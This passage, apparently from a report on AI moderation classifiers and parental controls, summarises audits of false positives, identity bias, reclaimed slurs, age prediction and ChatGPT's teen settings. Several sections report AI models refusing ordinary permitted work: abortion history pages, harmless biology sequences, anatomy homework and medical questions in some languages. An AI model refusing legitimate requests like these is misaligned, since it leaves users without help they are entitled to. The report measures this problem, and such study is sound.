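| Perspective | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% | 1.2% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% | 16.4% |
| Google | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% | 39.1% |

As with web filters, measured accuracy depends about as much on the test material as on the product. Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, wrongly flagged 1.2% of a collection of machine-written statements and 42.3% of a different collection. It also missed 75% of the hateful machine-written statements, which mostly avoid slurs. Google's own service missed only 2% of the hateful long comments but flagged more than half of the harmless ones.

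Half of the texts in each collection were hateful, a far higher share than on any ordinary website. That share doesn't by itself distort the false-positive rates, but the harmless texts in a hate-speech collection are probably harder to judge than ordinary conversation. The researchers also used each service's highest score among the relevant categories, which may have disadvantaged services with many categories.

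Better thresholds would have prevented some of these errors, because OpenAI's scores separated hateful from harmless statements much better than its verdicts did. They would not have helped Google on the short posts, where its scores ranked a hateful post above a harmless one only 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

The errors affected some groups more than others. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 machine-written statements about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of those 200. Hartmann and colleagues also swapped the names of groups in otherwise identical sentences and measured how much each word contributed to a score. They found that the services often treated words such as "black" as signs of hate. All five services also tended to flag counter-speech, meaning replies that challenge hateful comments, often by repeating some of their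 language. People who quote an insult to object to it may therefore have their replies filtered out.

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of disparity directly in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*. For each of nine identity groups, they divided the false-positive rate on texts about that group by the rate on all texts:

group's ratio = false-positive rate for texts about the group ÷ false-positive rate for all texts

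A ratio of 2 means that a service wrongly flags harmless texts about the group twice as often as it flags harmless texts in general. The researchers ran about 544,000 online comments and short posts and about 24,000 longer texts through five moderation systems. The longer texts were mostly plot summaries of films and television episodes. The researchers counted a summary as harmless if the film or episode had an age rating suitable for teenagers.

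OpenAI's service wrongly flagged about 20% of the harmless short texts. Its highest ratio was 2.19, for texts about non-Christian religions, which means it flagged about 44% of the harmless texts on that subject. It wrongly flagged only 3% of the harmless longer texts, but its highest ratio there was 5.05, for texts about men, which means it flagged about 15% of those. The most likely explanation is that films tagged as being about men contain more shootings, since violence was also the most common theme in a sample of wrongly flagged texts that the researchers read. A high ratio can therefore reflect what stories about a group tend to contain, as well as how a classifier reacts to the group's name.

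Proebsting and colleagues separated the two with a set of template sentences in which only the identity word changes. OpenAI had trained its classifier on such sentences, and it made no mistakes on them for most groups. But the ratio was still 3.59 for LGBT identities and 1.83 for straight ones. Training had apparently removed the bias for religion, race and disability but not for sexual orientation. In the wider data, the services were also more likely to label texts about gay or straight people as sexual, texts about disability as self-harm and texts about non-Christian religions as hateful. A parent or school that chooses to block only "sexual content" would therefore also block some material about gay people that isn't sexual.

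Both audits are fairly old. OpenAI has since replaced its text-only classifier, and Jigsaw is retiring Perspective, which had the smallest disparities in Proebsting and colleagues' comparison. Newer work suggests that the choice of supplier still matters a lot. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) tested seven systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. The systems rated identical sentences very differently, and the gaps were especially large for some groups.

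### Reclaimed slurs and dialect

Twitch, a live-streaming site, lets each streamer choose how strictly a classifier-based tool called AutoMod filters the audience's chat. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested AutoMod by sending more than 107,000 comments to private streams. At the strictest setting, it caught 22% of the hateful comments and blocked 16% of the harmless ones.

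AutoMod seemed to depend heavily on particular words. When the researchers took 110 hateful comments that it had missed and replaced the names of groups with slurs, it caught all of them. They then had GPT-4o write harmless sentences that used 20 sensitive phrases to educate or encourage people. AutoMod blocked 98.5% of these at the strictest setting and 89.5% at a milder one, so a streamer who wanted to protect a supportive conversation would have gained little by turning the filter down. Twitch's own guidelines allow such words when the speaker's good intent is clear. These percentages aren't typical error rates, because the test used only 20 phrases, all chosen to be difficult.

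The hardest cases are reclaimed slurs, words that members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four guard models and four general chatbots, most of them from 2024, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs (the n-word, the f-word and the b-word). Overall, the systems' agreement with the majority view of annotators from the groups concerned ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the n-word, nearly all the systems scored below zero.

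One guard model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post. The test was a little unfair, because WildGuard is designed to judge requests to a chatbot and none of the posts was a request. The results for OpenAI's service are more worrying. It often gave reclaimed posts high scores for hate or harassment but gave many genuinely insulting posts with the b-word a hate score near zero, so no change of threshold can fix both mistakes.

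The poor results for the n-word are hard to interpret because the annotators also disagreed with each other. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, recruited 21 people through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers to label the posts. On a similar scale from chance to perfect agreement, the annotators reached 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and only 0.06 for the n-word. The systems' performance follows the same order. A classifier can't closely match majority labels that are close to random, so part of the performance gap between the three words may come from the labels.

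The annotators also assumed that the author belonged to the group, which a moderation service cannot determine from a single post. Some of these errors would therefore remain even if a model interpreted the text perfectly, which is a good reason for a service not to remove such posts automatically.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) found that the verdicts of three guard models still correlated with those of a simple blocklist. Earlier researchers had found that blocklists of this kind removed harmless writing by gay people and sex educators. Some correlation is inevitable, because real pornography contains the blocked words. Measuring how often the guard models repeat the blocklist's mistakes would be more informative.

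The evidence on dialect has become more mixed. According to research that Hartmann and colleagues summarise, older classifiers associated features of African American English with hate speech. But *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that chatbots declined to answer more often when users said they belonged to a marginalised group than when they wrote in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. About 98% of the failures to answer were polite evasions rather than flat refusals. The test asked for a one-sentence completion and counted any request for more context as a refusal, so some of these replies may have been sensible. Still, searching only for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would have missed nearly all of these failures.

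### Questions about health, sex and gender

Some of the best evidence on reproductive health comes from Dai and colleagues' repeated tests. GPT-5 refused none of the Wikipedia pages in their abortion category until the start of September 2025, when its refusal rate jumped to 20%. GPT-4.1's rate reached 30% about a week later. GPT-5's entire rise came from two new refusals, for "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", so the category seems to contain only about ten pages. According to GPT-5's responses, the pages contained dangerous procedural details or medical instructions.

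The jump could have been chance, because there were so few pages and chatbots don't always give the same answer twice. The researchers therefore repeated several requests to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused the unrelated page "Skilled worker". It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the regular tests. The increase was therefore probably real, but a single test of each page could easily have been misleading. Dai and colleagues note that Texas was passing a law against abortion pills that week, but they have no evidence of a connection beyond the timing.

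Smaller models can behave much more erratically. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B answer a survey about abortion as each of 627 imaginary women. The model refused for between 8% and 10% of them in each run, but the rate was 8.1% for white women and 75% for those whose race was given as "Other". Sometimes it said that it could not promote abortion, and sometimes that the request involved a minor. The survey was the same for everyone, so the model was reacting to the description of the woman.

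Recent models rarely refuse general medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) put 400 open-ended medical questions to four models in each of nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the time (about 2 of 3,600 answers), Google's Gemini-3-Flash never refused, and the older GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time. About 14 of GPT-4o's 16 refusals were in Swahili or Zulu and none were in English or German, so an English-only test would have missed them all. Language made less difference for DeepSeek, which refused 2.5% of Dai and colleagues' Wikipedia pages in English and 2.7% in Chinese. It refused about 31% of the pages on politically sensitive Chinese subjects in either language, which looks much more like policy than error.

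HealMed's figures are encouraging, but they count only refusals that contained no useful information. A model that answered a question about contraception by telling the user to see a doctor, with one general sentence of advice, might not have counted. The questions also covered medicine as a whole, so the averages don't show whether chatbots do worse on sexual health. The web filters that Richardson and colleagues tested did much worse on sexual health than on health in general.

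For images, the problem may start with how a category is defined. *Queering the Audits* (2026) describes a workshop where four participants examined an imagined system for removing "sexually explicit" pictures. They thought the most important question was who had defined the term, because a definition based on conventional ideas about bodies could treat queer self-expression as sexual. Four people's concerns can't show how often this happens, but if they are right, an error rate measured against the service's own definition would not reveal the problem.

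### Very low averages

The lowest published false-positive rates come from systems with a much narrower task. Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" are meant to stop its chatbot, Claude, from giving out dangerous information, especially about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples based on written rules about what to allow. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude's free and Pro services. That increase, about 19 conversations, is too small to rule out chance.

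Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, about an eighth of the old rate. A first check that takes little compute now screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more thorough classifier, so a false alarm at the first stage no longer causes a refusal by itself. This is a large improvement even allowing for differences in how the company measured the two rates, and protection against misuse also improved.

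At 0.05%, a million harmless queries would still produce about 500 wrong refusals. The figure covers only these classifiers, so it does not measure how often Claude itself declines a question about sex or self-harm. It is also an average over all requests that month. Most of them were probably unrelated to weapons, so a classifier for dangerous chemistry was unlikely to flag them.

An average error rate can hide large differences between sets of questions, as the first version shows. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the research paper behind it, reports that the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of harmless chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, which has much harder, PhD-level questions.

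If a slice makes up a share *w* of all harmless traffic, the overall false-positive rate is:

overall rate = *w* × (rate in the slice) + (1 − *w*) × (rate everywhere else)

Suppose that advanced chemistry makes up 1% of harmless requests. If the classifiers wrongly refused 26.05% of those, or about one in four, and only 0.12% of other harmless requests, the overall error rate would be 0.38%. If advanced chemistry made up only 0.1% of harmless requests, its wrongful refusals would add less than 0.03 percentage points to the overall rate. The company could then halve or double the error rate for chemists with almost no change in the published figure.

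At the same level of protection, larger classifiers did better on both sets of questions, so the high rate was partly due to limited capability and may since have fallen. But newer models still have trouble with some kinds of requests. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked several models to screen 200 biological sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37 of the 100 harmless ones and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Few users will ask a chatbot to screen a protein, so a biologist could get refusals like these every day without visibly changing the average across all users.

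## Do parental controls on chatbots do what parents set them to do?

ChatGPT's parental controls, some of which depend on a classifier, are well documented. OpenAI describes them in detail, and two outside groups have tested them by posing as children and teenagers. Both groups found that ChatGPT seldom gave dangerous instructions and that alerts to parents were rare and hard to predict.

### What a parent can set

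OpenAI introduced the controls in September 2025. A parent and a teenager must both agree to link their accounts. Either can unlink them at any time, but the parent gets a notice if the teenager does. In August 2026 the company added ChatGPT for Teens, a set of settings, classifiers and interface features that it applies to any account it knows or predicts belongs to someone aged 13 to 17. Teenagers get this version even if no parent has linked an account, but only linked parents can receive alerts.

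These are some of the main settings, with the defaults from OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a help page:

| Setting | Default | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Image generation, voice mode | On | Plain switch |
| Quiet hours, when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT | Off | Plain switch |
| Study hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode | Off | Plain switch for how a chat starts |
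| Reduce sensitive content | On | Depends on a judgement about what the conversation contains |
| Safety alerts to the parent | On | Software flags a conversation, and people usually review it |

Parental controls on chatbots mostly govern whether, when and where a child can use the chatbot, as Driscoll and colleagues point out. An exception is ChatGPT's "Reduce sensitive content" setting, which OpenAI says may make the chatbot more cautious about graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and content that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. The company does not guarantee that every response will be appropriate. Its help page doesn't give the setting's error rate or explain whether a separate classifier or the chatbot itself decides what is sensitive.

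A linked parent can turn the setting off, but the teenager can't. OpenAI's other protections for under-18s stay in place when it is off. A parent might turn it off to help with the essay on the Somme and find that ChatGPT still refuses to discuss the soldier's letter. The parent could not tell whether the setting or another safeguard had caused the original refusal. The change may also apply only to new conversations, so a teenager who returned to the old one could get the same refusal even if no other safeguard applied.

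OpenAI sends parents alerts in three situations: when trained reviewers identify a serious self-harm concern, when they identify signs of disordered eating that could point to a health problem, and when OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over conversations about violence. An alert describes the type of concern but includes none of the conversation. OpenAI warns parents that the alerts are not real-time monitoring and may miss things.

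### Seven risk areas and one inbox

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) tested the controls before ChatGPT for Teens existed. They set up a child's account with parental controls on and monitored the linked parent's email inbox. Their tests covered seven risk areas: physical harm, pornography, privacy violations, health advice, fraud, hate speech and malware.

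Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the first version of each question in the voice of a child. A program then reworded the questions, up to 15 times each, in search of versions that drew an inappropriate answer. Finally, human testers typed selected questions into the ordinary ChatGPT website and recorded four measures:

- Alerts: the share of sessions that triggered a message to the parent.
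- Leak-through: the share of sessions in which ChatGPT gave an inappropriate reply.
- Overblocking: the share of harmless, educational questions close to a risky subject that ChatGPT refused or heavily censored.
- Visible interventions: the share of sessions in which ChatGPT showed a warning or offered a safer version of the answer.

ChatGPT 5 judged whether the replies were appropriate. People then checked every reply that it had marked as inappropriate and a tenth of the rest. Three of the four measures varied by risk area like this:

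| Risk area | Alerts | Leak-through | Visible interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Some (the highest rate) | Almost none | Frequent |
| Pornography | Some | Low | Frequent |
| Health advice | Some | Low | Occasional |
| Privacy, fraud, hate speech, malware | 0% in each | Almost none | Uncommon |

Ersoz and colleagues give numbers only for the rates that were zero. They show the others as shades on a chart and do not report how many sessions they ran. The number of sessions matters even for the zeros. If 300 sessions produced no alerts, the true rate would probably be below 1%, but if 20 sessions produced none, it could be as high as 14%.

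The paper gives examples of overblocking but no figures. ChatGPT refused harmless questions about anatomy homework, historical material that quoted slurs, and how to protect a computer from hackers. The paper calls such refusals common and found them most pronounced when a question contained a keyword from the risky category. Twitch's AutoMod had the same weakness. Parents were not notified of these refusals, so a parent with an empty inbox could not tell whether ChatGPT had refused to help their child with harmless homework questions.

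The results are a poor guide to how often this happens to real children. No specialist in child development checked the questions, and the rewording made them more likely than a typical child's question to provoke a bad answer. A ChatGPT judge may also miss the same problems ChatGPT does, and people reviewed only a small part of what it approved. The study covered one product, which has since changed.

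The alerts about pornography are puzzling, because OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) described alerts only for signs that a teenager might be considering self-harm. In one of the testers' worked examples, an alert arrived four minutes after a question about making a firecracker for a science project. Either OpenAI was alerting parents more widely than it had announced, or the testers, who paired alerts with sessions by time and snippets of content, matched some alerts to the wrong sessions.

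### Did OpenAI mean the alerts to be narrow?

The missing alerts about fraud, privacy, hate speech and malware are probably not classification errors. OpenAI does not list those subjects among the reasons for an alert, so even a perfect classifier would have sent none. In July 2026 the company extended the alerts to accounts it had banned for violent activity. An update to OpenAI's *家長控制簡介* (2025), the Chinese edition of its launch announcement, describes these notifications as "designed to be narrow" and not meant to cover fiction, gaming, news, politics, general anger or abstract questions.

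There is a good case for keeping alerts narrow, because teenagers may stop confiding in a chatbot, or switch to one with fewer safeguards, if they think it reports to their parents. Experts in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) worried that constant oversight would undermine the openness that makes such a chatbot useful. Outside a crisis, they preferred that the chatbot suggest practical help or a professional, though many parents in the study wanted to know more.

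False alarms are another reason. Few teenagers are in acute distress at any one time, so even an accurate classifier can flag more teenagers wrongly than rightly. Human review can remove many of these errors, but it takes time and requires a stranger to read the conversation.

Privacy is a weaker reason for hiding wrong refusals from parents. Ersoz and colleagues suggest sending parents a summary of harmless questions that ChatGPT blocked, so that they can adjust the controls. A system that could reliably identify those questions would not have blocked them, so the summary would have to cover every refusal. If it listed their subjects, it could reveal that a teenager had been asking about sexuality. A count of refusals would reveal much less and still give the parent a reason to ask what had happened.

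Narrowness also can't excuse a missed alert about self-harm, since that is what OpenAI built the system to detect.

### Alerts about self-harm and eating disorders

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested those alerts directly in its October 2026 assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens*. The Institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that wants OpenAI to keep under-18s off ChatGPT until it is safer. The group also receives funding from OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026).

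Testers created more than a dozen accounts, linked each to a parent's account and posed as one of four invented teenagers in crisis. Two of the teenagers had eating disorders, one was suicidal and one was harming herself. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and the testers were explicit about the crisis from the first few exchanges. None of the parents' accounts received an alert.

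The testers did receive four alerts during a broader set of mental-health tests, from accounts they had used for weeks. Two came before ChatGPT for Teens launched, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after. The two after the launch arrived within an hour. The Institute concluded that alerts depend more on a history of troubling conversations than on how serious any one conversation is. If so, a teenager's first disclosure might never reach a parent.

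OpenAI disputed this, replying that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). The Institute checked and found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than the three hours OpenAI had mentioned and others for longer. It stood by its conclusion but did not say how many accounts were in each group. If ten accounts had been linked for long enough, the lack of alerts would be strong evidence of a problem, but with only two or three, it would prove little.

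The new accounts were also on ChatGPT's free plan, while all four alerts came from tests on paid accounts. OpenAI didn't turn on eating-disorder alerts until 10 September, so earlier sessions couldn't have triggered one. The Institute's explanation is plausible, but to confirm it, testers would need to link new accounts a day in advance and repeat the conversations.

Even if OpenAI is right about the delay, parents had reason to think they were protected when they were not, because OpenAI added the waiting period to its help page only after the Institute's test. A delay of several hours could matter most to parents who link accounts because they are already worried about their child that evening.

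The four alerts are not enough to calculate a catch rate. Psychiatrists judged that 792 of the prompts sent from these accounts warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline, but a prompt can warrant a crisis resource without warranting an alert to a parent. One alert can also cover a whole conversation. An alert is also not always the right response. The suicidal teenager in the Institute's test had lost her mother and lived with an abusive father, and alerting him might have put her in more danger.

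### Replies before and after the launch

The Institute had already tested ChatGPT in July and early August, so it could send the same prompts again after the launch. Its psychiatrists had picked out 201 mental-health prompts that called for a crisis resource. This is how often ChatGPT's replies to a 13-year-old's linked account included various kinds of help:

| Type of help | Before launch | After launch |
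|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The drop from 77% to 74% is about six prompts and could be chance. The drop in replies that named a hotline is less likely to be chance, especially for depression, where the share fell from 63% to 3%. But the Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings may not have caused the drops.

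ChatGPT also supplied a crisis resource in 27 of its replies to the 30 prompts about ADHD, though the psychiatrists judged that none of those prompts called for one. Teenagers who see such referrals all the time may stop reading them.

OpenAI told Fried that its own, larger dataset showed an increase in hotline information displayed to under-18s over the same period. Both findings could be true, because the Institute measured a rate on a fixed set of prompts, whereas a total across all teenagers would rise if more of them used ChatGPT in September than in July.

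Results were mixed on the subjects that "Reduce sensitive content" covers. ChatGPT refused requests for romantic or sexual roleplay both before and after the launch, though it sometimes went along with milder relationship talk. It was less consistent about violence, and sometimes said it would not act out a scene and then did. The Institute also found no meaningful difference between the replies to a 13-year-old's account and a 17-year-old's, although many parents would want one.

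ChatGPT seems to give dangerous instructions much less often than it used to. In August 2025, before the parental controls existed, the Center for Countering Digital Hate classified more than half of 1,200 ChatGPT responses to supposed teenagers as dangerous, according to PBS. The parental controls may not explain the drop, because the model has also changed and the tests used different questions. Ersoz and colleagues found that older models gave more inappropriate replies than the current one, even on the same child's account.

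Neither they nor the Institute published a comparison of the same questions with "Reduce sensitive content" on and off. Their results describe what a teenager gets from ChatGPT as a whole, so a parent can't use them to work out what that switch adds. OpenAI published its first evaluations specific to under-18s in August 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes them as tests of how OpenAI's models handle difficult sensitive-content cases. By that description, they don't measure what a parent's switch changes either.

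### A default or a lock?

Study hours can fall short of what a parent wants because of their design rather than a classifier. A parent can schedule times when new chats start in study mode, which gives hints and asks questions instead of giving the answer. The Institute found that teenagers could easily leave study mode during those hours, and counted this as a failure. OpenAI told Fried that this was intentional, and that it had designed study hours as a flexible default after consulting education experts and teenagers.

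OpenAI's help page accurately describes study hours as a choice about how new chats start. But they appear in the same list as quiet hours, which do block access, apart from a workaround that the Institute found, so a parent could easily assume that both settings are enforced. Study hours have low fidelity for that parent, but a parent who wanted only a nudge towards better habits would get roughly what they asked for.

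Homework reminders, another feature of ChatGPT for Teens, have a similar problem. They are supposed to appear when the software detects that a teenager seems to be looking for a shortcut. Testers asked ChatGPT to complete an assignment in 80 runs with study mode off. A reminder appeared in 91% of the runs, but ChatGPT completed the assignment in all of them, up from about 80% before the launch. A more accurate classifier would hardly help a parent who wanted the child to do the work, because the reminder is only a suggestion.

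### Teen settings on other chatbots

Common Sense Media also tested how ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI handled conversations about mental health, using teen accounts with protections turned on where they were available. Its November 2025 report found that the chatbots repeatedly failed to respond properly to conditions such as anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis. The test examined the quality of support, so it is more relevant to underblocking and missed crises than to whether a parent's settings work.

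The group's overall ratings are even harder to use for measuring how faithfully controls follow parents' settings. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute lists Google's Gemini with teen protections as "High Risk" and Meta AI as "Unacceptable Risk". In its 2026 assessment of ChatGPT, the Institute based the rating on how severe and how likely each harm was. A chatbot could therefore carry out every parental setting exactly and still get a bad rating if the settings did not cover a serious harm.

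Some AI products have no parental setting to test. In July 2026 the Institute rated the AI features in Google Search an unacceptable risk to children, partly because families could not opt out of them, according to CSBA's *New risk assessment of AI features included in Google Search*. The Institute also found that the features repeatedly missed signs of a child in crisis.

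## What happens when a classifier overrules the user's own choice?

OpenAI runs a classifier that guesses whether a ChatGPT user is under 18, and the company can act on that guess instead of the date of birth the user gave. A thirty-year-old who gave a true date of birth can therefore still get the version for teenagers. In September 2025, OpenAI also began sending some messages to a different model from the one the user had picked. In both cases, a classifier determines whether the user's choice takes effect. A wrong guess about age can affect every later conversation until somebody corrects it.

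### When a date of birth is not enough

OpenAI announced its plan to predict users' ages in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) and began the rollout in January 2026. A child can type in any date of birth, so the company wanted evidence that is harder to fake. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the classifier uses the account's age, the times of day the user is typically active, changes in usage over time and the user's stated age. The company's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics people discuss. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* groups it with YouTube's system.

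The stated age is only one of several signals, so the others can outweigh it. Predictions also change, so an account that has had the adult version for a year may move to the teen version, which limits content such as gore and sexual roleplay. The user then gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. An outside company, Persona, handles the verification and may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or, in Italy, both. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age.

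If an updated prediction has moved an adult out of the adult version, they can verify their age at any time. Other users have to check whether their account offers verification, and a bug on phones has been showing the option to some people who can't use it.

Once a user has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account, so adults don't have to prove their age again every few months. But a sixteen-year-old who passes verification once, perhaps by using an older brother's face, would also avoid age prediction from then on.

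### Minors whom ChatGPT takes for adults

The only public figure for the classifier's accuracy comes from *The Wall Street Journal*, which reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point mistaken minors for adults about 12% of the time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm performed to industry standards and that no such system would be completely foolproof.

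The 12% figure mattered because OpenAI was preparing an "adult mode" that would allow erotic text conversations. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced the idea in October 2025. In January the company's advisory council on wellbeing objected unanimously, partly because it expected minors to find a way in, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI postponed the launch in early March and put it on hold indefinitely later that month. AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reported that the company first wanted long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment, and that staff and investors had objected. The age classifier's 12% figure therefore doesn't fully explain the delay. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that there was still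 no launch date.

About 100 million under-18s were using ChatGPT each week, and both Engadget and The Decoder concluded that a 12% error rate could let millions of them into erotic chats. Multiplying the two numbers gives 12 million, but this is a rough figure because the error rate was measured at an unspecified time, and neither outlet explains which minors it was measured on.

That last point matters because a teenager who gives a true age goes into the teen version without any guesswork. Suppose 70 million of the 100 million give their true age and the other 30 million claim to be adults. If the classifier misses 12% of those 30 million, 3.6 million minors get the adult version. If the 12% is an average over all 100 million, 12 million minors get it, and the classifier misses 40% of those who lied. Teenagers who lie about their age are also likely to be harder to catch than other minors,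 since their stated age, one of the classifier's signals, is false.

Not everyone the classifier takes for an adult will look for erotica, either. AFP describes the plan as being for "verified adult users", which might have meant a stricter check than a prediction that the user is an adult. But the calculation may also leave out some minors. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky point out that nobody outside the company knows how well it detects teenagers who are logged out, and those users have no account history to examine.

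The Youth AI Safety Institute ran the one independent test of whether ChatGPT moves minors to its teen version. It registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and had testers use them as if they were in middle school. Over seven days, during and outside school hours, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats about puberty, locker combinations, summer camp and homework. Some said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version and nobody had to verify their age. A parent who read those replies could easily have assumed that the teen protections were on.

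The test is weak evidence about the classifier's overall miss rate, because the accounts were new and their users were adults pretending to be children. The classifier looks at patterns over time, so it might have identified them as minors in the third week. Still, if it missed only 12% of minors and its errors were independent, it would miss three in a row about 0.2% of the time. The test is stronger evidence about what happens to a child in the first week. The result is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's policy of defaulting to the teen version when it has incomplete information or isn't confident, since that policy seems to cover a week-old account whose user claims to be both 19 and 13.

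### Adults whom ChatGPT takes for minors

OpenAI's age prediction has also made the opposite mistake, putting adults in the teen version of ChatGPT, since testing began a couple of months before the wider rollout, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*. The article describes "more than a few" such subscribers but gives no count, and correctly classified users have no reason to post about it. It suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions on subjects that interest teenagers may trigger the mistake. That is plausible, but OpenAI has not confirmed which signals cause most of the errors.

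OpenAI's announcements and help page don't state how often it misclassifies adults as minors or minors as adults. Its under-18 evaluations test the chatbot's answers, not the accuracy of its age predictions. The Institute also found that OpenAI had published no safety data for individual features that outsiders could use to check its claims.

We don't know what share of adults the classifier mistakes for minors. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September 2026. If roughly 900 million of them are adults, even a 1% error rate would put 9 million adults in the teen version.

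It would also mean that many of the accounts the classifier moves belong to adults. Suppose again that 30 million minors claim to be adults, and that the classifier catches 88% of them, or 26.4 million. About a quarter of the accounts it moves would belong to adults if it misclassified 1% of adults, and 63% would if it misclassified 5%. The same base-rate effect makes most of a filter's blocks wrong when the content it targets is rare.

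The 12% figure means little without this other rate, because OpenAI can lower either one by raising the other. For example, a classifier that put everybody in the teen version would never mistake a minor for an adult. OpenAI defaults to the teen version when in doubt, which should already have moved the threshold in that direction, but nobody outside the company can tell how far.

### Appealing with a selfie

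If an adult appeals with a selfie, another classifier will probably estimate their age. Persona may send OpenAI an estimated age instead of a date of birth, which suggests that it sometimes estimates age from the user's face.

Most independent measurements of age estimation test estimates made from faces. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) evaluated six such algorithms in 2024. On a large set of visa photos, the average error had fallen to 3.1 years, from 4.3 years in its 2014 tests. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces. Australia's government-funded Age Assurance Technology Trial, which reported in 2025, looked at a wider range of methods, including inferring age from behaviour, but its error measurements also came mostly from faces. Neither project's results show how well ChatGPT guesses users' ages from what they ask about and when they use it, so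 they are more useful for judging the appeal.

Suppose a face-based system is off by three years on average, and that its errors follow a bell curve and don't lean towards guessing too old or too young. These are the chances that it would accept people of different ages:

| Real age | Accepted if the estimate must be 18 or over | Accepted if the estimate must be 25 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30% | 1% |
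| 19 | 60% | 6% |
| 30 | More than 99% | 91% |

A cut-off of 18 lets through nearly a third of sixteen-year-olds and still turns away 40% of nineteen-year-olds. A cut-off of 25 stops almost all the sixteen-year-olds, but nearly every nineteen-year-old has to show a document. A more accurate algorithm would improve most of these numbers, but with a cut-off of 25 it would turn away even more nineteen-year-olds, because it would less often mistake them for people over 25. OpenAI's help page doesn't give Persona's cut-off, but people just over 18 will have the most trouble whatever it is. They are probably also the adults whose use of ChatGPT looks most like a teenager's, so the two classifiers may well fail the same people.

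Submitting a government document avoids having age estimated from a face, but it reveals more about the user. One Reddit user quoted by TechRadar called the system a "great way to force people to upload selfies", and another threatened to cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for one. OpenAI promises that it never sees the image, but this answers only part of the objection because Persona does. TechRadar reported in January that Persona gives OpenAI only a yes or no, whereas the current help page lists a date of birth or an age prediction.

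Some adults will give up and stay in the teen version. As with requests to unblock a website, the override corrects only the mistakes that people are willing to challenge. People who dislike having their conversations used to guess their age also have to verify it to stop the guessing.

### Picking one model and getting another

ChatGPT has let users choose between models. When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025, many users demanded the older GPT-4o back, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*.

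On 2 September, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would soon overrule the user's choice of model in some sensitive conversations, such as those showing "signs of acute distress". ChatGPT already had a router, software that decides which model should handle a message. OpenAI planned to have the router send these conversations to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through a problem before answering. In its own tests, OpenAI had found that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

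In late September, users noticed that ChatGPT was switching models. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then said the system might do this when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The switch was temporary and applied to single messages, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder pointed out that these topics covered much more than acute distress, and that users who didn't ask might never know the model had changed.

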